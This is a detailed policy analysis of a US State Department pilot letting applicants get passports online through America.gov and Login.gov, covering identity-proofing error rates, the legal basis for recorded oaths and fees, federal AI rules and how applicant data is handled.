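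Defenders of the chatbot can point out that its links let anyone compare an answer with its source, and that many of its first-day answers embarrassed the president. But Oberoi notes that the site also advises visitors to double-check important information. An applicant who does this ends up reading the State Department's page anyway, so the chatbot has saved her only the search. When the chatbot refuses to answer, there is no source to check.

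TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* calls the site useful but questions its direction, because handling passports and Medicare will require far more trust than answering questions. That difference suggests a reasonable division of labor, in which the chatbot finds the right service and a fixed form with known rules determines who can use it. Some agencies are already building specialized tools that people would reach through America.gov. The federal personnel office launched a test version of a chatbot for workforce data in October 2026 and plans to connect it to the site, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). For passports, the specialized tool could be the pilot's own eligibility questions, provided that the chatbot sends people to them instead of deciding eligibility itself.

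## Can online identity checks replace an appearance in person?

An applicant who passes the pilot's eligibility questions still has to show that she is the person named in her documents. Login.gov's software takes over most of this check from the agent at the counter, and it can look up records that a postal clerk can't. But in the government's test of similar products, even the best one rejected about one honest person in ten, and there is almost no public data on how many impostors such checks let through.

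### What an agent can see

At a counter, the agent has the applicant, her license and her proof of citizenship together. The agent compares her face with the license photo and can also tilt the card to see its hologram, feel for raised letters, or ask her a question if something looks wrong. Under the Department of Commerce's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), the agent puts the papers in an addressed envelope or bag and hands it to a courier, so the applicant can't swap a document after the agent has looked at it.

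The agent's main weakness is having no records to check the ID against. A librarian working as an agent in Ohio has only the ID card and some training to go on, and may rarely see a license from Hawaii. A passport specialist searches the databases later but never sees the applicant in person.

### What the software checks instead

Specialists call this kind of checking identity proofing. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), an audit of Login.gov, divides it into three stages.

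The first step is to work out which person the applicant claims to be. There may be thousands of John Smiths, so the service uses a birth date, an address and a Social Security number to pick out the right one. Under the federal standard, knowing a Social Security number doesn't count as evidence of identity, because many other people may know it too.

Next, the applicant photographs both sides of the license for the service to check. As GAO described the process in 2024, software compared the pictures with a template for that type of license, looked for signs of tampering, and checked that the printed text matched the barcode. The service then checked that the name, birth date and Social Security number belonged to one person, and that the license details matched the state's record. It also sent a code to a phone registered to the applicant.

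The data company LexisNexis ran most of these checks at the time. According to *Xcelerate and Socure take $163M Login.gov identity proofing work into mobile IDs* (Kimery, 2026), contractors including Xcelerate and Socure have since joined the work, so the software behind a given check may have changed.

The last stage checks whether the license belongs to the applicant. Government Executive (2025) reported that she takes a selfie, which Login.gov compares with her ID photo. Face comparison software typically converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. It accepts the pair if the score is above a set threshold.

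The service needs both to compare faces and to check for a live person. These are different tests, although Sanchez describes the pilot's liveness check as facial recognition. A thief who holds up a picture of the license's owner might pass the face comparison, because it is the right face, but should fail the liveness check. The comparison should stop a thief who uses their own face, which would pass the liveness check.

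The State Department employee who later reviews the recorded oath can't ask the applicant a question or have her turn her head.

### How many honest people would the checks turn away?

These systems make false matches, where the software accepts two different people's faces as the same person, and false rejections, where the process turns away a genuine applicant with a genuine license. Raising the threshold for a face match reduces false matches but increases false rejections, for instance of people whose license photo is eight years old.

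The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the federal standard for identity proofing as part of its SP 800-63 series. In the current version, revision 4, *Identity Proofing Requirements* allows face comparison software to wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 pairs of images of the same person, and document software to wrongly reject at most 1 in 10 genuine documents.

Suppose 100,000 honest people apply, and the software performs exactly at those limits:

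- The document check rejects 10 percent of them, or 10,000 people.
- The face comparison rejects 1 percent of the remaining 90,000, or 900 people.
- Together, the two checks turn away 10,900 people, or 10.9 percent.

A service could therefore meet both limits and still reject more than one honest applicant in ten, even before counting people who fail the liveness check or whose records don't match. In this example, photographs of licenses cause eleven times as many rejections as face recognition, which gets most of the public attention.

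A good service should do better than the limits, and people can often try again. If the result of the second attempt didn't depend on the first, only about 1,200 of the 100,000 would fail twice. But someone with a scratched license and an old phone will probably fail for the same reason each time, so the true number would be higher.

The limits on wrongly accepting people vary just as much. Face comparison may produce at most one false match in 10,000, so if 100,000 impostors each used a random stranger's license, about ten would pass that step, though real impostors can look for someone who resembles them. Document software may accept up to 10 percent of false documents, and liveness checks must accept fewer than 7 percent of impostor attacks in testing. The main reason to combine the checks is that an impostor has to get past all of them.

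### Login.gov's record against the standard

The NIST standard sorts identity proofing into levels. At identity assurance level 2 (IAL2), a service must collect evidence such as a driver's license and link it to the applicant, which it can do remotely. Revision 3, the previous version, required a physical or biometric comparison for that link, such as matching the applicant's face to the photo on the ID. Revision 4 also allows other methods, such as a code sent to the applicant's postal address or phone. IAL3 requires the applicant to be physically present. The pilot's combination of a license, an address check and a liveness check looks like IAL2, although Sanchez doesn't name the level.

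For years, Login.gov sold IAL2 checks that it didn't provide. From 2018, its agreements with other agencies said that it met IAL2, but it never compared users with the photos on their IDs. GSA runs both Login.gov and America.gov, and its inspector general investigated after the agency's lawyers reported possible misconduct. The GSA Office of Inspector General's March 2023 report, *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, concluded that GSA had misled its customers.

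Some people told the investigators that the Login.gov team knew about the gap as early as 2018. In 2021, Dave Zvenyach, who directed the division responsible for Login.gov, decided not to pursue selfie matching or liveness checks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA officials misled agencies about Login-dot-gov* (2023). GSA notified its customers in February 2022 but kept billing them. GAO found that GSA charged IAL2 customers more than $10 million through May of that year.

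GSA had reason to be wary of face matching. Its tests had found that major commercial systems rejected Black users disproportionately often, which it blamed on racially unbalanced training data, according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*. This was a reasonable argument for leaving out the selfie, but it did not justify charging agencies as if the service met a standard that required a comparison.

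Login.gov has since added the missing step, selfie comparison, which it began testing with one agency in May 2024. That October, Kantara, an independent assessor, certified Login.gov at IAL2 for a process that includes face matching and liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*. Around the same time, Login.gov's program director said GSA had carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's identity service on track to meet key standards, program director says* (2024).

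That certification was for revision 3 of the standard. As of July 31, 2026, Login.gov considered itself compliant with revision 4, but the outside assessment was still in progress. Given the service's history, the assessor's finding will deserve much more weight than Login.gov's own.

Passing the IAL2 check doesn't guarantee that an account is genuine. In April 2025, an unnamed organization flagged numerous suspicious accounts that had passed Login.gov's IAL2 check, and the service's anti-fraud team confirmed that they showed signs of fraud. Biometric Update found this in a partly redacted GSA contracting document. Without the number of accounts, it's impossible to say how serious the failure was. It's also unclear when the accounts were opened, and whether the account holders took the selfie check or went to a post office, where a clerk compares the person with the ID.

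The government has nevertheless become more dependent on Login.gov. On August 31, 2026, the White House budget director issued a memo to all agencies that makes Login.gov the standard way for the public to sign in (Vought, 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*). The memo leaves agencies responsible for applying suitable identity controls to their own services, so the State Department could add its own checks for passports, and it probably should.

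### What tests of similar products found

The most detailed public test is GSA's own. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 3,991 people whom GSA recruited between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used their own phones to photograph an ID and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers counted a false rejection whenever a product turned away a genuine person, whichever step caused it. They replaced the companies' names with animal code names.

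| Product | Honest people rejected | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
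| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

To find the margins, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their participants and measured how far a group's rejection rate could differ from the product's average by chance. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside its margin.

The clearest result is that the products differ widely. Out of 100,000 honest applicants, Marmot would reject 10,500 and Hedgehog 53,100, so a government that chose the wrong supplier could turn away half the people it meant to serve. Equity alone is a poor test of a product, because Hedgehog rejected people of every group at similar but very high rates.

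The study gives weaker support to the claim that the best product treats everyone equally. Under Marmot's margin, a product could reject 15 percent of a group, a rate more than 40 percent worse than average, and still count as equitable. NIST's current rule is stricter, allowing results for any demographic group to be at most 25 percent worse than for the whole population, but it applies only to the face and liveness technology. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people, and three more products came close to the upper limit for that group. A larger sample might have shown that some of those differences were real.

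The overall rates could be too high or too low for the pilot. The results leave out people who gave up partway, who may have struggled most with the technology, so the true rates could be higher. They could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to retake a blurry picture, as a real applicant would. The products are also anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether Login.gov uses any of them.

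Login.gov's program director pointed out that the study's error rate covers the whole process rather than face matching alone. She also said that GSA uses a face matching algorithm that did well in NIST's tests, Government Executive (2024) reported. Her first point is right but not very reassuring, because an applicant has to pass the whole process, and even an excellent face matching algorithm doesn't help someone whose license the software can't read.

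According to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, the agency planned to examine which step rejected the most people and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. GSA promised full results in 2025. These details would be more useful to the pilot than the overall rate, because the department could fix a bad camera screen much more easily than a bad algorithm.

In its 2023 Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, the Department of Homeland Security separately tested document validation, matching a face to the document, and liveness, as Fatima and colleagues explain. Separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, while GSA's design better captures what happens when a real person tries all the steps in poor light at home. Arun Vemury, an identity technology adviser at Homeland Security, said of such products, "we don't really have a lot of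 information about how well they work."

Figures from live services are hard to compare. The Small Business Administration told GAO that 30 to 40 percent of its users failed while creating Login.gov accounts, but that figure includes people confused by the sign-in options and predates the selfie step. Biometric Update reported that pass rates at the IRS started at 30 to 40 percent and more than doubled after the agency moved from older password systems to face-based checks by a private company, ID.me.

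As of October 2024, Login.gov didn't publish its pass rate. Its director told Nextgov/FCW that people in the field define the rate differently. The definitions differ because someone who quits halfway might be a fraudster, a frustrated citizen or a person who was interrupted. Login.gov could publish several figures and explain what each one measures.

### Fraud at the counter and online

Appearing in person has never guaranteed that an applicant is who they claim to be. In 2009, GAO reported that an undercover investigator had obtained four genuine US passports with counterfeit or fraudulently obtained documents. One of those applications used the Social Security number of a man who had died in 1965. The next year, GAO reported on seven more fraudulent applications, two of which the State Department caught. It issued passports for the other five but recovered two of them from the mail.

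These tests are old, and specialists now use a Social Security system that shows whether a number's owner is alive. But the tests remain useful because they show how in-person checks failed. An impostor who puts their own photo on a forged license will match it, whether a clerk or a computer compares them. Catching the impostor depends on spotting the forgery or finding a conflict in the records. Online proofing has an advantage in checking records, and NIST now requires every identity service to check that the applicant isn't listed as dead.

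Every online check depends on images the applicant's device sends. Generative AI can now produce convincing pictures and video of a person, and an attacker may be able to submit these in place of what a real camera sees. NIST warns that all types of remote proofing are vulnerable to this in some way. It requires services to look for signs that an image didn't come from a genuine camera and to analyze it for manipulation, but acknowledges that liveness checks can't stop every such attack.

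*Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) reports that GSA has been adding cryptographic, biometric and device-based defenses. The biggest open question about the pilot's security is how well these defenses work against current AI tools. GSA's equity study doesn't answer it, because the published results left out fraud detection and the participants finished before the recent progress in AI video.

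The recorded oath offers less protection if all applicants recite the same declaration, because a forger knows the script in advance and can keep trying until the video looks right. For live video interviews, NIST requires unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face. The department could similarly give each applicant a random phrase to read and a short time to record it, but Sanchez doesn't mention any such measure.

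Attackers can also make many more attempts online, because they can try stolen identities from home instead of taking forged papers to one post office counter at a time and risking arrest at each. To counter fraud on this larger scale, Login.gov checks for suspicious devices and patterns of behavior, and it now lets each person have only one account verified at IAL2.

It seems odd, then, that the pilot doesn't accept mobile driver's licenses, which Login.gov began adding in September 2026. States sign these licenses digitally, and Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) describes them as impossible to forge. Applicants who used them also wouldn't have to photograph their licenses, a step that may be why so many are falsely rejected. But the roadmap lists skipping the selfie as another benefit, and the State Department may want a new picture of the applicant's face. It may also have written its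 rules before the feature was ready.

A mistake in the pilot could spread to other services. Login.gov has accepted passports as proof of identity since 2025 and checks them against State Department records. If an impostor got a passport through the pilot, it would match those records, and the impostor could use it to pass identity checks at other agencies. A passport issued by mistake at a counter carries the same risk, but the first check there doesn't depend on Login.gov. In the pilot, Login.gov could end up relying on a passport that the department issued partly because Login.gov had approved the applicant.

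### Why naturalization certificates may make this safer

The pilot's first group is new citizens, whose Certificates of Naturalization, unlike birth certificates, include a photograph of the holder. USCIS also has a file on every person it naturalizes. An official with access to that file could confirm that the certificate is real and compare the photo with the applicant's license, selfie and oath video. An impostor would need to match a record made before the passport application began, which is much harder than forging a card.

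Done properly, this would be a stronger check than the one at the counter, where the agent has only the paper certificate. It would also help with AI-generated video, because even a perfect imitation would fail the comparison if it showed the wrong face. An impostor who imitated the right face could still pass, so the liveness check would still matter.

It is unconfirmed whether the department makes this comparison. Collecting the USCIS registration number suggests that someone looks it up, but Sanchez doesn't say that anyone does, or that a reviewer sees the photo on file. The department could say whether it makes the comparison without helping criminals, and that answer would do more than any other to settle how safe the first phase is.

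The department has records on former passport holders, including an old photograph. This works well for someone whose passport expired when they were 40. For a 30-year-old who last had a passport at age nine, the photo is nearly useless for comparing faces, though the file still confirms that the department once accepted the applicant's citizenship.

Birth certificates will be the main difficulty because they have no photograph. An official could confirm that a certificate was genuine and still not know whether it belonged to the applicant. The department would have to link the two using the license, the selfie and any other records it could find.

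### Who might fail, and what they can do

About one adult in ten has no valid driver's license or state ID, according to Login.gov's *Program Roadmap*, and 12 percent of households have no internet access at home.

The new citizens in the pilot's first group have unusually good citizenship records, but some may have trouble with other records. Some change their name when they naturalize. If a woman's naturalization certificate has her new name but her license and Social Security record still have the old one, the software could report a mismatch even though every document is genuine. Others have lived in the country for only a few years and have little financial history, which can make it harder for a data company to confirm their address.

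NIST requires identity services to provide a way to resolve failures, and to make it easy to find and use. It also recommends trusted referees, who are staff trained to help people who can't get through the usual process. Login.gov has a 24-hour contact center and, for some agencies, offers in-person checks at more than 18,000 post offices. A clerk there scans a barcode from the online process and compares the person with their ID. The *Program Roadmap* reports that post offices turned away 1 percent of the users who went to one because their evidence was insufficient or invalid.

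That 1 percent can't be fairly compared with the 10.5 percent for the best product in GSA's study, because post office visitors have already entered their details online and passed the record checks, and they know which ID to bring. Still, the low figure suggests that a clerk can help many of the people whose main trouble is photographing a card.

It isn't clear whether pilot applicants can use this post office check. If they can, it may not save them much effort, because many post offices also take paper passport applications. An applicant who fails the online check could show the same license at the counter and apply on paper with Form DS-11.

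For now, an applicant who is wrongly rejected online loses only some time and has to make a trip she would have had to make anyway. The department can therefore be strict during the pilot, rejecting doubtful cases and sending them to a person. That strictness would be much harder to justify if online applications led the government to close counters.

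## What legal authority does the pilot have, and which AI rules apply?

The pilot still requires applicants to take an oath, but they no longer have to visit a counter. Whether the State Department may make this change depends on a statute, which only Congress can change, and a regulation, which the department wrote and can amend. No court or legal scholar appears to have examined the pilot yet, so the legal arguments below are analysis, not settled law.

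### What the statute and the regulation require

Section 213 of title 22 of the US Code requires every passport applicant to sign and submit a written application that truthfully states the required facts. Someone who has never had a US passport must also swear an oath verifying the application "before a person" whom the Secretary of State has authorized to take such oaths, according to the April 2026 text on PolicyRisk, a site that republishes federal law.

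The words "in person" come from the department's own regulation, section 51.21 of title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, rather than from that sentence. In the eCFR, the government's online version of its regulations, *Execution of passport application* (current on August 14, 2026) requires first-time applicants to apply "by appearing in person before a passport agent" or an acceptance agent, and to swear the oath before that agent. The stated purpose is "to assist in establishing identity".

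The difference matters because the pilot admits both first-time applicants and former passport holders. A newly naturalized citizen applying for a first passport has to satisfy both the statute's oath requirement and the regulation. A 30-year-old who had a passport as a child has already been issued one, so only the regulation requires him to swear an oath before someone. The department could therefore remove the legal obstacle for former passport holders by amending its own regulation, but for first-time applicants it also needs an oath that fits the statute's wording.

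### Could a notice waive the appearance?

In August 2026, less than three months before it announced the pilot, the department proposed to widen online renewal. It wanted to drop the requirements in section 51.21 that applicants be in the United States and that their passports have no more than a year left. The department said these limits "cannot be removed by any action other than rulemaking", the formal process for changing a regulation. It invited public comments for 60 days. The proposal left the paragraph on personal appearance unchanged.

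The requirement to appear in person is in the same section, so the same reasoning should apply to it. The history of online renewal supports this. The State Department published a final rule allowing online renewal in December 2021, before it opened a deliberately limited first version in 2022, so it didn't treat the small scale as a reason to skip rulemaking.

The department has also written explicit exceptions into its passport rules. Under the eCFR's *Minors*, a senior passport officer can excuse a child from appearing. The paragraph on personal appearance refers only to that exception, which suggests that first-time adults can't get a similar waiver. Elsewhere in section 51.21, a senior officer can accept a mailed application from someone whose last passport is more than 15 years old. That might cover some of the pilot's former passport holders, but only if they apply by mail.

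Sanchez doesn't mention what legal authority the pilot notice cites. Public Notice 13173 may itself be a rule, since the department gives its rules public notice numbers too, as it did with the 2021 rule on online renewal (Public Notice 11609). If the November document temporarily amended section 51.21, there would be no conflict with the regulation. If the department skipped public comment, it might still have to justify that, but the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, has exceptions, including for good cause and for foreign affairs.

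If the document left the regulation as it was, the department's best argument is probably that it adopted the appearance requirement as a procedure for its own purposes and may relax it. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let an agency relax such a rule because nobody had shown substantial harm. The pilot is voluntary, and Login.gov's checks serve the regulation's stated purpose of establishing identity. The department also explained in the Federal Register (2007) that the criminal and other checks it runs during passport review don't require the applicant to appear.

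But the Supreme Court was addressing the relaxing of a rule in a particular case. The pilot would set aside a mandatory requirement for whole categories of people for a year, which looks much more like changing the rule than making an exception to it.

The department could also argue that a video counts as appearing in person. The wording of section 51.21 makes this difficult, because it has separate headings for applications "by personal appearance" and "by mail or on-line". Or the department could rely on its fiscal 2025 authorization act, in which Congress told it to pursue online applications for first-time adults. The act helps show that Congress wanted the change, but the department could have complied by amending the regulation, so the instruction doesn't obviously excuse it from doing so.

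The pilot would have a fairly strong legal basis under the regulation's text if it relied on an amendment, but not if it relied on a waiver alone. The press accounts don't make clear which the department chose.

It's hard to see who would sue over the pilot, because applicants gain from it and anyone who dislikes it can still apply in person. A county clerk's office that loses $35 fees to the online process might have a claim, but it would first have to show that the pilot had cost it money.

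The risk for applicants seems small. The State Department's regulations let it revoke a passport that someone "illegally, fraudulently or erroneously obtained", and a court ruling against the pilot could in theory raise the question of whether that covers passports issued through it. But the department would have little reason to revoke the passports of citizens who had followed its instructions, and losing a passport wouldn't take away anyone's citizenship.

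### Does a recorded oath count?

Amending the regulation wouldn't settle whether the recorded oath satisfies the statute. The statute requires a first-time applicant to swear "before" an authorized person, and in the pilot no official is present, even by video link, when the applicant records the oath.

The reviewer probably has the authority to administer oaths. The eCFR's *Passport agents and passport acceptance agents* allows the assistant secretary for consular affairs to designate department employees and contractors to administer passport oaths. The regulations call these people "passport agents", the same term Sanchez uses for whoever reviews the video. If she means it in the legal sense, the reviewer could be a contractor.

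It is less certain that an official who watches a recorded oath later is administering it. The department can point out that the oath requirement in section 213 doesn't mention physical presence or timing. Under the pilot, an official still watches the applicant's oath before the department issues a passport. The recording also preserves the applicant's exact words, which a signature on a paper form doesn't.

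On the other hand, swearing an oath "before" someone ordinarily means that they hear it as it is sworn. The department's rules for acceptance agents fit this reading, since an agent must certify that the applicant "personally appeared" and took the oath that the agent administered. Those duties don't apply to the pilot's reviewers, but they show how the department has expected the oath to work.

Having the applicant speak "under penalty of perjury" doesn't clearly solve the problem. Another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1746, generally lets people replace a sworn statement with a signed, written declaration under penalty of perjury. But it excludes oaths that a person must take before a specified official other than a notary. An oath before someone empowered by the Secretary of State seems to fall within that exclusion. The department could reply that section 213 doesn't specify a particular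 official, only a class of people the Secretary chooses.

The recorded oath is therefore legally defensible but uncertain, and for first-time applicants it may be a more lasting problem than the regulation. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so a State Department rule declaring that recorded oaths count would help less than it once would have.

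A live video call would be easier to defend, because an official could administer the oath as the applicant took it. But it would require appointments or staff on standby, making the process less convenient. Alternatively, Congress could add a sentence to section 213 allowing recorded oaths.

Knowingly making a false statement in a passport application is a federal crime, whether or not the oath is valid.

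### The legal basis for the $35 fee

The department says it is keeping the execution fee because of the work of reviewing the oath and the identity evidence. That reason doesn't match section 51.51 of the regulation very well, which provides for the fee "when the applicant is required to execute the application in person" before someone authorized to administer oaths.

If the department treats the recording as an appearance in person, the fee fits the regulation, but it has to defend a strained reading of "in person". If it has waived the appearance, it needs another basis for the fee. It could argue that the general rule still requires these applicants to appear and that the pilot excuses them, though it would be odd to charge people for a step they have been excused from.

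The statute on passport fees, 22 U.S.C. 214, is less restrictive. It provides for a fee for executing an application and doesn't limit that fee to applications made in person. But it requires the Secretary to set the fee by regulation, so the cleanest solution would again be to amend the regulation.

The department has insisted on a strict reading of the fee rules for nonprofit libraries. Defending its order to them in February 2026, a spokesperson said that federal law and regulations "clearly prohibit non-governmental organizations" from collecting and keeping the fees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). That position will make it harder for the department to argue for a loose reading of "in person" in its own case.

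### Which decisions AI may influence

The passport regulations already prevent software from approving a passport by itself. Section 51.5 assigns that decision to a "passport authorizing officer", who must be a US citizen and a government employee. The officer must examine the application and all supporting documents, photographs and statements, following the department's guidance.

The recorded oath is presumably one of those statements, so the officer who decides the application should examine it even if a contractor has already watched it. It's less clear whether the officer must also see the license images and selfie, because the applicant submits those to Login.gov, not directly to the State Department. If they don't count as part of the application, the officer could rely entirely on Login.gov's result and still comply with section 51.5.

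Other rules cover AI that influences a decision without formally making it. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum allows limited pilots to run without meeting all of these requirements.

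By that definition, the America.gov chatbot is probably not high-impact when it explains which form to use. It can give bad advice, but the applicant makes the choice and can check the official page. That would change if the chatbot's output determined who could enter the pilot. A fixed questionnaire used for the same screening might not count as AI.

The label fits the face comparison and liveness check better. If the software rejects an applicant and nobody reviews the result, its output is the main reason she can't apply online. The department could respond that she can still apply on paper, so the software affects only how she applies, not whether she gets a passport. That argument is weaker for someone who lives far from a passport counter.

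The passport decision has a legal effect, but whether it counts as an AI decision depends on whether software gives the officer a score or recommendation, and how much the officer relies on it. An officer with two and a half minutes per application might accept nearly every recommendation. The software could then be a principal basis for the decision, even though a person formally makes it. There is no public evidence that the pilot works this way.

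Agencies also list their AI uses in public inventories. The relevant entries for the pilot would be GSA's for America.gov and Login.gov, and the State Department's for passport processing.

### What an applicant can do about a mistake

An applicant who fails the Login.gov check hasn't been refused a passport, because the State Department hasn't decided anything. The passport regulations therefore don't entitle her to a written explanation or a hearing.

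An applicant has to prove both her identity and her citizenship. The department may ask for any additional evidence it considers necessary, so a pilot applicant could still have to produce her original naturalization certificate. If she doesn't respond by the deadline, the department will deny the application.

The department must explain a denial in writing, with specific reasons. To try again, the applicant generally has to submit a new application and pay the application and execution fees again, which total $165 for a passport book. Neither fee is normally refundable. The department may choose to reopen the old application instead.

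The regulations allow a hearing only for certain kinds of refusal, such as one based on an outstanding felony warrant. The applicant must request it within 60 days of receiving the notice. For an applicant in the United States, the hearing takes place in Washington at her own expense, and she has to show that the refusal was improper. The hearing officer is generally an employee of the bureau that issues passports and only makes a recommendation. A senior passport official then decides, and there is no further appeal within the department.

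The list of refusals that qualify for a hearing doesn't include those for failing to prove identity or citizenship, or for a missing or carelessly entered Social Security number. An applicant denied on one of these grounds would get written reasons but no hearing. These are the problems that an unreadable scan or a mismatched record would be most likely to cause.

She could still go to court. Under 8 U.S.C. 1503, a person in the United States can sue if the government denies them a right on the ground that they aren't a US national. For someone whose only problem is a bad photo of a driver's license, a new application would cost far less than a lawsuit.

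If the department issues a passport containing its own mistake, it can replace the passport without charge. The pilot could make it harder to tell who made the mistake. If the review screen shows a wrong birth date and the applicant confirms it without noticing, the department might treat the error as hers.

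## What happens to the information applicants provide?

Pilot applicants give personal information to America.gov, Login.gov and the State Department, and Login.gov passes some of it to private companies. GSA published a detailed account of Login.gov's data handling in March 2026, eight months before the pilot, but much less is public about the chatbot and the oath videos. The biggest dispute over passport data is about the State Department's October 2026 proposal to share passport records to check whether people are eligible to vote. The proposal could affect anyone who has ever applied for a passport, not only pilot applicants.

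### How the Privacy Act works

The Privacy Act of 1974 protects records about US citizens and permanent residents that a federal agency looks up by name, Social Security number or other identifier. For each group of such records, the agency must publish a system of records notice, which explains what information the agency keeps, why, and who outside the agency may receive it.

Employees may see a record if their work requires it, but the agency generally needs the person's written consent to disclose the record to anyone outside, including another federal agency. The Act makes about a dozen exceptions. The most flexible is for "routine uses", which don't have to be common or minor. The State Department's internal manual defines a routine use as an outside disclosure that the agency has published and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the information.

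An agency can add a routine use by announcing it and giving the public at least 30 days to comment, without asking the people in the records. Telling a border officer whether a passport is valid is clearly compatible with issuing passports, and selling applicants' addresses to a travel company clearly isn't, but voter checks are harder to judge.

### What America.gov and Google receive

People can ask the chatbot questions without signing in, but they may still reveal who they are. If someone uploads a letter from USCIS and asks what it means, the letter probably contains their name, address and registration number.

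America.gov launched with a privacy pledge, but code in Login.gov, which handles sign-in for the portal, raised questions about tracking (Kimery, 2026, *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*). The questions concerned analytics and a persistent browser identifier, which lets a site recognize the same browser on later visits.

It isn't clear how long America.gov keeps questions and uploaded files, or whether Google and SpaceXAI, which supply its models, can see them or use them for training. One reason to ask is that companies such as Google disclose that they may use consumer data from their other services to train models or personalize chatbots, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot makers' policies.

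Government contracts can be stricter than consumer terms. GSA runs another AI service, USAi, and tells its users that the companies supplying the models have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. GSA could make the same promise for America.gov, but the USAi policy doesn't apply there. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to bar AI contractors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent, but it's debatable whether a question typed by a member of the public counts as government data.

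Application details may go to different places than chatbot questions. Applicants enter their details on America.gov, but the State Department hosts the systems behind it. If the details go straight into those systems, the AI companies may never receive them. If America.gov also keeps a copy that staff can look up by name, GSA would need a records notice for it. Neither agency appears to have explained which arrangement the pilot uses.

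### What Login.gov and its contractors keep

The fullest public account of the identity check is GSA's *Login.gov Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). It describes Login.gov in general, so the pilot's arrangements could differ.

Login.gov stores the user's name, address, birth date, Social Security number, phone number and email address. It encrypts most of this so that staff can't read it without the user's password. Some staff can see the email address, the phone number used for sign-in and a scrambled version of the Social Security number.

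The license photographs and the selfie go to outside contractors, which GSA identified in March as LexisNexis and Socure. The companies may keep the data for up to a year, or longer during a fraud investigation, and only Login.gov's anti-fraud team may look at it.

GSA is less consistent about whether it keeps its own copies. Its tables list the license images and the selfie as not stored in Login.gov, but the same document describes an encrypted Login.gov database that holds the contractors' fraud data, apparently including those images, for up to a year.

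LexisNexis and Socure built their products with machine learning. GSA states that nobody uses data from Login.gov's identity checks to develop those models further. This is the clearest promise about AI training in any part of the process. GSA says only that its agreements limit other commercial uses of the data.

Software on the page also records how applicants type, move the mouse and touch the screen, along with details such as their IP address, location and screen resolution. Fraud-detection contractors use this data to spot bots and stolen accounts. The one-year limit doesn't apply to this data, and GSA lets the contractors keep it until "business use ceases".

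Google receives some of this information, even from applicants who never use the chatbot, because Login.gov uses Google's reCAPTCHA service to detect bots. GSA's promise about model development appears in a passage about LexisNexis and Socure, and it isn't clear whether the promise also covers reCAPTCHA.

According to the assessment, after the applicant consents by entering her password, Login.gov normally sends the partner agency her name, address, birth date, Social Security number and phone number, but not the license images or the selfie. If the pilot follows this arrangement, the official watching her oath can't compare her face with her license. However, the State Department's stated reason for the $35 fee suggests that it may have arranged to receive more than other agencies do.

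Login.gov may also share data with other federal agencies to investigate suspected fraud or respond to a breach. A user can delete her account, but that may not delete the records the contractors hold, because GSA sends people who want to see or correct those records to the companies' own websites.

### What the State Department keeps

The department receives the passport photo, the answers on the form, some proof of citizenship and the oath video. It keeps passport applications in a system of records called STATE-26. The department's *Privacy Act; System of Records* (2015) amended the public notice for that system more than a decade before the pilot. It isn't clear whether the October 2026 revision mentions recordings of applicants.

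The videos are a new kind of passport record, since they capture an applicant's voice and moving face and perhaps the inside of their home. The department doesn't appear to have announced how long it will keep them or whether it may use them to train or test software. It could answer both questions by publishing a privacy assessment of the pilot. It has a good reason to keep the videos for a while, because a recording could be evidence in a fraud case, but keeping every applicant's video for decades would be harder to justify.

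In its August 2026 proposal on online renewal, the State Department responded to people's fears of identity theft by saying that it encrypts application data and that only authorized employees process applications, on controlled workstations. The next paragraph, however, refers to contractors who have access to passport records. The department has long allowed contractors this access. A 2008 State Department notice listed contractors who scan and enter data among the people who could receive the records, along with foreign governments and employers checking whether a passport is genuine.

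Applicants can ask to see their own files. Under the department's Privacy Act rules in the eCFR, a law enforcement liaison office within Passport Services handles these requests.

### The proposal to use passport records for voter checks

On October 23, 2026, the State Department published a new system of records notice for passport records. In it, the department proposed sharing the records with government agencies and unspecified nonprofit organizations to determine "voter eligibility", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

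The Justice Department had told a court about the plan a month earlier. Its filing, quoted by Saksa (2026) in *Trump administration will use passport data for voter citizenship checks*, described sharing passport data with organizations that use federal verification platforms, so they could check the identity or citizenship of "users accessing government websites and applications", as well as voters. Saksa writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder chairs the law firm representing the plaintiffs in that case, but the quoted passage is the government's own account.

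Checking a website user's passport is close to what Login.gov already does when someone offers a passport as ID, but checking a voter roll would involve people who never offered their passports as evidence.

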